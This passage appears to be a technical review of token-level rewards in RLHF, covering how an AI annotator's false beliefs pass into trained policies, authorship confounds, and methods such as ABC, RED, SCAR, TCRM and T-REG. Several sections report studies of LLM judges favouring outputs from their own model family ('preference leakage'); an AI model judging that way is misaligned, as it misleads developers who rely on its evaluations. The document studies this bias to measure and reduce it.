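Suppose two annotators each label 80% of facts correctly. The first makes random errors. If 100 answers wrongly name iron as the third most abundant element in the Earth's crust, it labels "iron" −1 about eighty times and +1 about twenty times. The average is −0.6, so a well-trained classifier penalises the word. The second annotator is consistently wrong about a fifth of the facts, including this one, so it labels "iron" +1 every time.

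| | Random slips | Fixed false beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Average label on "iron", 100 answers | −0.6 (standard error 0.08) | +1 |
| Average label on "iron", 10,000 answers | −0.6 (standard error 0.008) | +1 |
| Labels still wrong after a majority vote of five readings | 6% | 20% |

An annotator's random errors mostly slow the policy's learning, but the policy learns an annotator's consistent false beliefs. For example, if the annotator believes the answer to a question is iron when it is aluminum, every answer that names iron earns the reward. An annotator that rewrites answers could do further damage by replacing "aluminum" with "iron" in rejected answers that had this fact right. A vote among several annotators helps only if their false beliefs differ.

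Experiments that follow a particular false belief from an annotator's labels to a policy's answers are hard to find. *TLCR* appears to contain an accidental example. Its classifier penalises the wrong year in the answer about the chief executive of Mars, but gives a positive score to the words that follow, which name Grant F. Reid. The paper calls those words accurate, although Poul Weihrauch had replaced Reid in 2022. The error may not come from GPT-4, since Reid still held the post when the preference dataset came out.

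Researchers could test directly whether the policy picks up the annotator's errors by collecting questions that the annotator reliably gets wrong and asking the policy those questions before and after training. If the policy moved towards the annotator's wrong answers, and a policy trained on human labels did not, the errors would have come from the annotator.

### Quality or authorship?

Rewriting creates another problem, because the label depends on who wrote a token:

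| | Good words | Bad words |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the annotator | positive | positive |
| Written by the other model | neutral | negative |

The annotator's words are always labelled positive, even when an edit makes the answer worse, and the other model's words never are. A classifier could therefore separate every positive token from every negative one by recognising the annotator's style, without learning anything about quality. In *TLCR*, GPT-4 can also copy words from the chosen answer, so some positive tokens may not be in its own style.

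Style is detectable in whole answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a small model on answers by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3. A simple classifier could then tell which copy had written an answer 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Recognising the author of a single word like "aluminum" is much harder. But Claude 2's rewrite of the Earth's crust answer added twelve tokens in a row, two thirds of its positive tokens, and a passage of that length gives a classifier more evidence of who wrote it.

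The high accuracy that Xu and colleagues report for their reward model could also come partly from detecting authorship. If the evaluation pairs contained Claude 2's rewrites, the model could pick the "better" answer by its style, without judging its content.

To tell whether the classifier responds to style or quality, researchers would need examples in which the author of the words doesn't predict their label. They could have the annotator insert errors into good answers and paraphrase good passages without improving them, and have people correct some of the faulty answers. They would then test the trained classifier on good and bad words by each author.

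Suppose a classifier gives the annotator's words an average reward of 0.6 when they are good and 0.4 when they are bad, and gives the other model's words −0.1 and −0.3. Good words then score 0.2 higher than bad ones by the same author, but the annotator's words score 0.7 higher than equally good words by the other model, so the classifier would mostly have learned to detect which model wrote the words.

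The same examples could also improve the training data. Planted errors have the opposite bias to rewrites because the annotator writes the negative tokens, so mixing the two would make a token's authorship less predictive of its label. Methods that mark passages avoid this problem because the policy wrote every token the annotator labels, though the annotator might still mark unfamiliar wording as poor.

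### When a related model is the judge

GPT-4 wrote the rewrites for *TLCR* and scored the policies on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. Xu and colleagues used Claude 2 for the edits and Claude as the judge. In both cases, the judge might prefer the new policy because its writing is more like the judge's own.

Li and colleagues call this preference leakage. They gave 30,000 prompts to each of the three large models and trained Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B to imitate the answers. Then they compared the resulting student models in pairs, using the large models as judges. Write $W_{ij}$ for the win rate that judge $j$ gives the student of model $i$, and $\bar W_i$ for the average of $W_{ii}$ and $W_{ij}$. The preference leakage score is

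$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right)$$

If two students are equally good but each wins 62% of comparisons with its own teacher as judge and 38% with the other teacher, the score is 24%. The measured scores, averaged over two benchmarks, were:

| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
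| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The bias is large for two of the three pairs and practically absent for the third. All the large scores involve Gemini, so they may reflect that model's behavior as much as the behavior of judges in general.

The bias was smaller when the teacher and judge were less closely related. For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o. It fell to 2.8% with judges from an older series.

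The training method mattered too. The score was 5.2% when the large models only compared answers and the students learned from those comparisons through direct preference optimization. This method is closer to token-level training, where the policy never imitates the annotator's text directly. But having the annotator rewrite answers might produce a stronger bias than having it compare them, because rewriting gives the annotator's own words positive labels.

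These scores give a rough estimate of how much leakage could have affected the earlier results. For evenly matched students, a score of 5.2% means each judge adds about 2.6 points to its own student's win rate. Xu and colleagues' policy beat their baseline by 5.1 points, so a bias of that size would account for about half of the gain. A bias as large as the one under imitation would add about 12 points, more than the entire gain. Xu and colleagues had no human evaluation to check the gain against.

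The *TLCR* result is harder to attribute to bias in the judge. GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with graded token rewards to ordinary PPO in 77.2% of comparisons, and subtracting 12 points would still leave a clear lead. An ordinary reward model trained on the same GPT-4 rewrites produced a policy that scored below the PPO baseline. If GPT-4 favoured any policy trained on its edits, that policy should have benefited too. However, token rewards may pass on more of GPT-4's wording than a single score does.

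The human vote on 100 test prompts supports GPT-4's verdict on which method is better. It doesn't confirm the size of the lead, because people chose the best of four answers instead of comparing two. Human evaluators of summaries also favoured the method of Cao and colleagues. GPT-3.5 supplied their labels, but separate classifiers judged the results for sentiment and toxicity.

### Do judges favour familiar text?

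*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows, for four families of open-weight models from 2024, that comparing a judge's scores for different models can confuse bias with quality. A judge from the Yi family gave Yi's answers an average support of 0.497, which is 0.076 higher than the 0.421 they received from the other families' judges. Comparing only the Yi judge's own scores would miss this gap, because it gave other families' answers about the same support as Yi's.

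Awuni and colleagues compared different judges' scores for the same family's answers and found an average bias of 6.7 points, with individual families ranging from 3.4 to 8.4. No judge scored its own answers, and the bias did not shrink when they controlled for human judgements of quality.

Familiarity may explain much of the judges' preference for answers from their own model family. On average, they gave each token in those answers about twice the probability they gave each token in another family's answers. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. The study didn't train any policies, but it suggests how an annotator could pass on a preference for its own phrasing when it is meant to label quality.

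Li and colleagues tested the role of style more directly by having Qwen3-8B rewrite the students' answers while keeping their meaning. For the GPT and Gemini pair, removing stylistic habits reduced the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting habits reduced it to 9.8%. For the Llama and Gemini pair, either change reduced the score only from 18.8% to about 14.5%. Style seems to account for part of the bias, though the rewriting could also have changed the quality of the answers.

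The bias varies between model families and between versions of the same model. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges give higher scores to models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges do not. Claude 2 hardly favoured its own answers, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the scores of both its own answers and Claude 2's. The bias in the evaluation by Xu and colleagues therefore depends on which version of Claude was the judge, which they don't specify.

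*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that LLaVA-1.5, which reads images as well as text, tends to favour successors that reuse parts of its training pipeline. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found no consistent link between a judge's preferences and its model family in a small set of comparisons between Gemini and Claude.

A more recent test found no bias of this kind. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on dental hygiene coaching written by Claude Sonnet 5. None of their five judges met the criterion for favouring its own model family or the source of the training data. The test covered only 200 scenarios from a single field, so it doesn't prove that the judges were unbiased, and no dental expert graded the answers. Each judge also scored one answer at a time, which may reveal less bias than asking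 it to choose between two.

A developer can reduce the risk by using judges from other companies and having people check a sample of their verdicts. Instructions seem to help less. Taking human choices as correct, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrongly favoured models trained on its outputs 17.8 points more often than it wrongly favoured others. The gap was 18.3 points with a prompt against the bias and 15.6 when GPT-4 was asked to reason first. Adjusting the scores with a separate calibration set reduced it to 7.3.

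### Can a model be its own annotator?

Cao and colleagues also ran their method with Llama 2 as both policy and critic, so the policy could not have learned anything from a stronger model's labels. The policy's average worst toxicity score was 0.176, compared with 0.276 after ordinary PPO. Prompting Llama 2 to avoid toxic language, with up to three examples, gave 0.409 at best. The model could evidently recognise many toxic passages that it failed to avoid writing when asked.

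Training also progressed faster than with ordinary PPO on positive sentiment and summarization when Llama 2 acted as its own critic. But the overall scores still came from other models, so these policies did not learn from Llama 2's judgement alone.

Labeling toxicity and sentiment also requires little factual knowledge, whereas labeling factual errors depends on it. If the same model is both policy and critic, and it wrongly ranks iron as the third most abundant element in the Earth's crust, it will write "iron" as the policy and mark it correct as the critic. A stronger annotator makes errors too, but they are less likely to be the same as the policy's.

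Cao and colleagues warn that a fixed critic will struggle more as the policy improves, but they didn't measure this. The closest evidence comes from Min and colleagues, who trained an error detector on solutions by GPT-4o-mini. It performed reasonably well on solutions by Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but much worse on those by Gemini 2.0 Flash. These tests compared solutions from different models rather than from one policy as it improved. To test the warning, researchers would need people to label answers from several stages of the same training run, and would then compare the critic's accuracy at each stage.

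### Changing only the annotator

A clean test of what the reward model inherits would change only the annotator. RELC has two critics, but Cao and colleagues changed the policy along with the critic, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the annotator's effect.

Min and colleagues found that their detectors learned better from the combined labels of four models than from o4-mini's labels alone. They attribute this to different models finding different errors. If they are right, a detector trained on one model's labels learns to miss the errors that model misses.

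The experiment used different models for the training labels and the test labels so that a detector couldn't score well just by imitating its annotator. But OpenAI made both of the models that supplied the test labels for mathematics, GPT-5 and o3, and two of the four annotators, o4-mini and GPT-4.1. If models from one company tend to make the same mistakes, the test overstates the accuracy of those two annotators' labels. For programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced o3, which reduces this overlap. The experiment also evaluated only the detector, so it doesn't show how changing the annotator affects a policy.

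One comparison did include the resulting policies. Wang and colleagues found that a summarization policy trained with labels from human feedback did almost as well as one trained with labels from GPT-4o, at least on a measure based on word overlap.

A more informative experiment would have GPT, Claude and Gemini models label the same answers, train one policy on each set of labels, and have all three models and a group of people judge every policy. If every judge rated the same policy highest, its annotator probably gave better labels. If each policy did best with its own annotator as judge, the policies would have inherited preferences that the other judges don't share.

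### Prices, withdrawn models and terms of use

The earlier studies paid commercial annotators less than a cent per answer, but stronger annotators and repeated readings raise the price. Min and colleagues, who ruled out GPT-5 as too expensive, trained on about 49,000 labelled solutions. If four annotators each read every solution four times, at half a cent per reading, the labels would cost 8 cents per solution, or about $3,900. Human labels would cost around $81,000 at the $1.65 per example that Wu and colleagues paid.

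A provider can also withdraw the annotator. Li and colleagues had to switch their judge from Gemini 1.5 to Gemini 2.0 partway through their study because the older model was no longer available. *TLCR* relied on a preview version of GPT-4 from January 2024. A reward model trained on stored labels keeps working after such a change, but its developer can't label new answers to the same standard. Withdrawal affects RELC more because it calls the critic throughout training, so nobody can exactly repeat a run after the critic is gone. A developer can keep a copy of an open-weight annotator such as QwQ-32B.

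The provider's terms may rule out some uses of the annotator's labels. OpenAI's terms, for example, have prohibited customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models. Token labels are outputs too, so a developer needs to check the current terms before training a reward model on them, even if the policy is never trained on text the annotator wrote.

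## Can token rewards be obtained without a stronger annotator?

An annotator's labels can locate the tokens that earned or lost the reward and add knowledge that the reward model may lack. Several methods aim only to locate these tokens, and they get token rewards from a model the developer already has. This avoids the annotator's price, terms of use, errors and preferences. Comparing these methods with bought labels would also show how much the annotator's knowledge helps.

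### Dividing up the overall score

An ordinary reward model reads every token before it scores an answer. At the last token, its attention mechanism gives each token a weight, which determines how much that token contributes to the next stage of the computation. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use these weights to divide the score, a method they call attention-based credit (ABC). They take the weights from the model's last layer, average them over its parallel attention heads, and rescale them to add up to 1 over the answer. If $\alpha_t$ is the weight of token $t$ and $c$ is the share of the score to spread, the reward is

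$$r_t = c\,\alpha_t R(x,y) + (1-c)\,[t=T]\,R(x,y)$$

where the bracket is 1 at the last token and 0 elsewhere.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, use the reward model differently. The layer that produces a score at the last token can also produce one at every earlier token. Each token's reward is the change in that score:

$$r_t = R(x,y_{\le t}) - R(x,y_{<t})$$

Suppose the reward model gives the Mercury sentence −1 and puts 40% of its attention on "largest". Suppose also that its score is 0 for the prompt alone, 0.2 after "Mercury is the", −0.9 after "largest" and −0.8 just before "Sun". The methods then divide the score as follows, with $c$ at 1 for ABC:

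| | Mercury is the | largest | planet … to the | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single final reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Evenly spread | −0.20 | −0.07 | −0.67 | −0.07 |
| ABC | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| RED | +0.2 | −1.1 | +0.1 | −0.2 |

ABC gives every token in an answer the same sign, a weakness that Chan and colleagues acknowledge. If the reward model failed to detect the error and gave the sentence +1, "largest" would get the biggest reward. RED can reward some tokens and penalize others in the same answer.

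The token rewards from either method add up to the overall score, minus the score of the prompt alone in RED's case, so they can't change which answer is best, unlike the labels in *TLCR* and *TEXT2GRAD*. But if the reward model scores "iron" above "aluminum", dividing its score differently won't correct the mistake.

This guarantee also has little bearing on individual PPO updates, which depend on each token's return. If the score is spread evenly and the last of fifteen words is wrong, that word's return falls by only a fifteenth of the drop in the score. The rest of the drop is taken from the rewards of earlier words. ABC has the same problem when a late mistake gets little attention. With RED, the rewards from token $t$ onward add up to $R(x,y) - R(x,y_{<t})$, so each token's return reflects its full effect on the final score.

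### Does it matter how the score is divided?

In a dialogue experiment by Chan and colleagues, ordinary PPO averaged a reward of 5.78 during training and ABC averaged 6.55. Spreading the score evenly across tokens averaged 6.44, which is 86% of ABC's gain over PPO, without any information about which tokens mattered. On film reviews, spreading the score evenly did worse than ordinary PPO (6.60 against 7.21) and ABC did better than both (8.32), so the attention weights seem to have helped there. Ordinary PPO became unstable when the reviews were long, but the versions with a reward at every token did not. Chan and colleagues didn't search extensively for PPO settings that might have prevented this.

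Later experiments were less favourable to ABC. When Li, Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to answer questions, ABC reached a reward of −0.43, compared with 1.46 for ordinary PPO and 3.48 for RED. They also had GPT-4 compare each policy's answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning:

| Starting model | Method | Reward | GPT-4: wins | GPT-4: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
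| LLaMA-7B | PPO | 1.46 | 33.5% | 31.5% |
| LLaMA-7B | RED | 3.48 | 59.5% | 20.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | PPO | 3.97 | 38.0% | 25.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | RED | 5.63 | 44.5% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PPO | 4.16 | 28.5% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RED | 4.50 | 33.5% | 28.5% |

RED raised the reward for all three models, but only the oldest model's answers clearly improved when GPT-4 judged them. For the two newer models, wins and losses increased by about the same amount. The lead of wins over losses rose from 12.5 to 13 points for Llama 3 and fell from 6.5 to 5 for Qwen.

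Li, Li and colleagues also added random noise to RED's token rewards and adjusted the last reward to keep the total unchanged. The noise was as large as the rewards' normal variation, but a policy trained on the noisy rewards still beat ordinary PPO. They conclude that the division of the total reward among tokens doesn't have to be accurate to be useful. But the noisy rewards still included the original ones, so a run with noise alone would have been a better test of whether accuracy matters.

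*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to divide the score among the parts of an answer, estimating them by scoring the answer with different parts blanked out. In the paper's example, a review calls some scenes "disturbing to sit through" but ends by praising the story. SCAR gives the quoted phrase a negative total, while ABC gives most words almost nothing and the final full stop a large share.

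AI judges preferred SCAR's policy to ordinary PPO's in 61.2% of comparisons on summaries and 56.3% on dialogue. They preferred it to ABC's almost as often (60.3% and 54.9%), which suggests that ABC was only slightly better than ordinary PPO. Spreading the score evenly did worse than ordinary PPO on dialogue (6.17 against 6.93), although the experiment used Chan and colleagues' own code, so merely spreading the score doesn't reliably help.

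SCAR also takes much more computation. An answer with 20 parts has over a million combinations, so Cao, Zhang and colleagues use an approximation that requires computation proportional to the square of the number of parts. On summaries, SCAR still earned less reward per hour of computing than ABC when it scored single tokens, but it earned more than any baseline when it scored phrases.

### Training a reward model to predict the outcome

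RED and SCAR depend on scores for incomplete answers, but the usual training loss covers only complete ones. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Alex Nikulkov of Meta tested how well these partial scores identify the better answer by comparing the scores for the first halves of chosen and rejected answers. Seven ordinary reward models scored the chosen answer's half higher 48% to 60% of the time, and five were within about two points of chance.

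His alternative, temporally coherent reward modelling (TCRM), adds two losses to the Bradley-Terry loss. Write $R_k$ for the score after token $k$, where token $K$ is the last:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lookahead}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big(R_k - \text{sg}[R_K]\big)^2 \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(R_{k-1} - \text{sg}[R_k]\big)^2$$

The operator sg ("stop gradient") holds the later score fixed, so training moves only the earlier score towards it. Nikulkov weights the lookahead loss by 0.01 and the smoothness loss by 0.1.

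The lookahead loss trains each partial score to predict the answer's final score. Because the loss is a squared error, the best prediction is the average. If ten training answers begin with the same words, and eight end with a score of +1 and two with −1, the loss is lowest when the shared beginning scores 0.6. The smoothness loss trains each score to predict the next one, which leads to the same value in the ideal case and reduces random jumps. PPO's value function learns from the same two kinds of target.

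With these losses, accuracy on half-finished answers rose to between 57.6% and 88.9%. A 32-billion-parameter model did best, and its accuracy on complete answers hardly changed (93.6%, compared with 93.5% without the losses). Accuracy also depends on the data. On a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, an 8-billion-parameter TCRM was right on 66.1% of half-finished pairs and 72.5% of complete ones.

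A reward model that predicts outcomes can replace PPO's value function. In Nikulkov's experiment, using one frozen model for both purposes cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%. The answers did not improve, however. A judge model preferred a TCRM policy in 33.7% of comparisons and the ordinary PPO policy in 34.3%. (That TCRM policy used a lightly retrained copy as its value function.)

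Nikulkov's frozen setup is closely related to RED, although it didn't use the score changes as rewards. With $\gamma\lambda$ at 1, as in these runs, the advantage of token $t$ is $R(x,y) - R(x,y_{<t})$, which equals the sum of RED's rewards from that token onward. RED uses ordinary reward models, so if accurate partial scores saved computation without improving the answers, accurate credit assignment is a doubtful explanation for RED's gains.

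### Finding errors in mathematics

Nikulkov also tested TCRM on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the earliest wrong step in a mathematical solution or recognise that there is none. His 8-billion-parameter model had learned only from whether final answers were correct. The best model trained on step labels scored far higher, but it was also nine times larger:

| Reward model | Training labels | Average F1 |
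|---|---|---|
| TCRM, Llama-3.1-8B | final answers | 44.9 |
| ABC, applied to that model | final answers | 24.7 |
| Two RLHFlow models, Llama-3.1-8B | steps | 26.6 and 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | steps | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | steps | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | steps | 78.3 |

Size explains little of the gap, since the 7-billion-parameter version of the best model scored only 4.8 points lower. The Qwen models had the advantage of starting from a model specialised in mathematics. Among models starting from the same Llama model, TCRM beat both of those trained on step labels. So step labels can be very valuable, but their value depends heavily on their quality and on the model trained on them.

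TCRM's own training data mattered too. When Nikulkov trained the same Llama model on general preferences instead of mathematics, it scored only 23.7.

### A verdict on the token or a change in the outlook

An annotator who gives a token a negative label is judging the token itself, while a change in predicted score measures how much the token altered the expected result, given how such answers usually continue. Nikulkov acknowledges as a limitation that the score predicts the outcome of the finished answer and doesn't measure the quality of the text so far.

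In one of his examples, the question is "What is the capital of Italy?" and the answer is "It is Rome". The score falls at "It is" and rises sharply at "Rome", because the reward model gives direct answers higher scores. An annotator would probably consider "It is" neutral. In another example, the answer lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers but has 10 in place of 8. The score drops at the 10 and partly recovers as correct numbers follow.

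The change also depends on what the policy usually writes. Suppose an answer about the Earth's crust scores +1 if it names aluminum as the third element and −1 if it names iron:

| Chance that the policy writes "aluminum" | Expected score beforehand | Change at "aluminum" | Change at "iron" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 99% | +0.98 | +0.02 | −1.98 |

An annotator would give the words the same labels in both rows, but the change in score is close to zero for a correct word that the policy already writes reliably.

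If the predictions are accurate for the current policy, the average change is zero. In the second row, 0.99 × 0.02 equals 0.01 × 1.98, so the increases and decreases cancel. Ordinary padding therefore adds no reward on average, which removes the incentive for length that summed labels can create.

PPO's advantage is meant to measure this change, so a perfect outcome predictor would make an annotator's labels unnecessary for credit assignment. The labels are more useful when the overall score does not reflect an error, or when a person needs to know which words are wrong.

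### Scoring sentences instead of tokens

In *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that a single token often carries too little meaning to judge. They set each sentence's reward to the change in score from its beginning to its end, as RED does for tokens, and train the reward model on ordinary preferences between whole answers.

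To do this, they need to combine the sentence scores into one. Adding them with equal weights would cancel all the intermediate scores and leave an ordinary reward model, so they use learned weights $w_i$:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\,\big(R(x,s_{\le i}) - R(x,s_{<i})\big)$$

where $s_{\le i}$ is the answer up to the end of sentence $i$. The weights add up to 1 and come from an attention mechanism that compares each partial answer with the whole.

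The resulting model was 2.7% more accurate on average than an ordinary reward model on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better of two answers. Qiu and colleagues then trained 3-billion-parameter policies with several kinds of reward. DeepSeek-V3 compared their answers to 805 prompts:

| Sentence-level policy compared with | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
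| Policy trained on one score per answer | 58.5% | 51.4% |
| Policy trained on token scores | 53.4% | 62.8% |
| Policy trained on sentence scores from an ordinary reward model | 76.5% | 59.5% |

Adjusting for length removes most of the lead over ordinary rewards. It increases the lead over token rewards, probably because the judge favoured the token policy's long answers. Qiu and colleagues mention that this policy was verbose.

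This compares sentence and token scores directly, but both reward models learned from preferences between whole answers, and the token-level model had no token labels. The result therefore doesn't show that sentence scores would beat a model trained on GPT-4's edits.

The last row of the table seems to conflict with RED, which takes its rewards from an ordinary reward model in the same way but reports good results. The training algorithms may explain the difference. RED did best with PPO, whose value function can learn to cancel predictable errors in the partial scores. Qiu and colleagues used Reinforce++, which has no value function, so those errors affect the updates directly.

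### Asking the policy for its own labels

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, get verdicts on tokens from the model they are about to train. They show it a finished answer with a prompt to rewrite it as a better one: more helpful, correct, coherent and concise. Another prompt asks for a worse version. The model doesn't actually write either version. Zhou and colleagues only record how probable each token of the original answer would be under the two prompts. If these probabilities are $p_b$ and $p_w$, the token's reward is

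$$\hat r_t = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_b}{p_w}\right) - 0.5 = \frac{p_b}{p_b+p_w} - 0.5$$

If "iron" in the answer about the Earth's crust has a probability of 0.02 under the prompt for a better version and 0.30 under the prompt for a worse one, its reward is 0.02/0.32 − 0.5, or about −0.44. This is close to the minimum of −0.5. If "silicon" has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, its reward is +0.1. A word that is equally probable under both prompts gets zero.

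The reward depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so 0.001 and 0.0001 give the same +0.41 as 0.9 and 0.09. A tiny difference in probability between two improbable wordings can therefore produce a large reward. Like any policy that criticises itself, this one could also give "iron" a positive reward because of a false belief.

T-REG limits the damage from such errors by giving the token rewards a secondary role. The main training signal is direct preference optimization (DPO) on whole answers. The full loss for a preference pair is

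$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - a\,w\,\beta\sum_{y\in\{y_w,\,y_l\}}\sum_t \hat r_t \log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $a$ scales the token rewards and ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, and $\beta$ is DPO's scaling factor. The weight $w$ is close to 1 when the policy ranks the pair wrongly and close to 0 when it clearly ranks the pair correctly, so the token rewards have the most influence on pairs the policy hasn't yet learned.

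Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-adjusted win rate of 50.8% on AlpacaEval 2 with T-REG, compared with 47.0% with DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, its win rate was 40.3% with T-REG and 35.9% with DPO. Gemma-2-9B gained less, improving by 1.4 and 1.6 points. Without the weight $w$, Llama's win rates were 48.0% and 35.1%, so a large part of the improvement depended on when the token rewards applied.

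Zhou and colleagues checked the accuracy of T-REG's learned token rewards on only a few examples. A control with random token rewards would be useful here too. T-REG also relies on outside judgement, because a separate reward model created each preference pair by choosing the best and worst of five answers.

### When are outside labels worth their price?

The case for an outside annotator is strongest when the annotator has information that the overall score leaves out, such as test results or a source document, because no method of dividing the score can recover that information. The ProcessBench results also suggest that good labels are worth obtaining when a task has checkable steps and the developer needs to know where an error is.

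If the overall score is already good and the aim is only to learn from it faster, ABC, RED and TCRM are better first choices. ABC and RED add almost no computation, and TCRM can reduce it. A developer could also use the annotator to improve the overall score, then use RED to divide that score among the tokens. This would use the annotator's knowledge without requiring it to mark where each error starts and ends.

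The policy experiments with ABC, RED, SCAR, T-REG, TCRM and sentence scores don't include token labels from a stronger model as a baseline. A useful test would start from one policy and one set of preference pairs, then compare a single final score, the same score spread evenly, RED with an ordinary reward model, RED with TCRM, and token labels from a stronger model. It would also include a version where the stronger model gives only an overall score and RED divides it among the tokens. If that version worked as well as the stronger model's token labels, the benefit would come from the model's judgement of the whole answer, not its labels on particular tokens. People should judge at least some of the answers, taking length into account.
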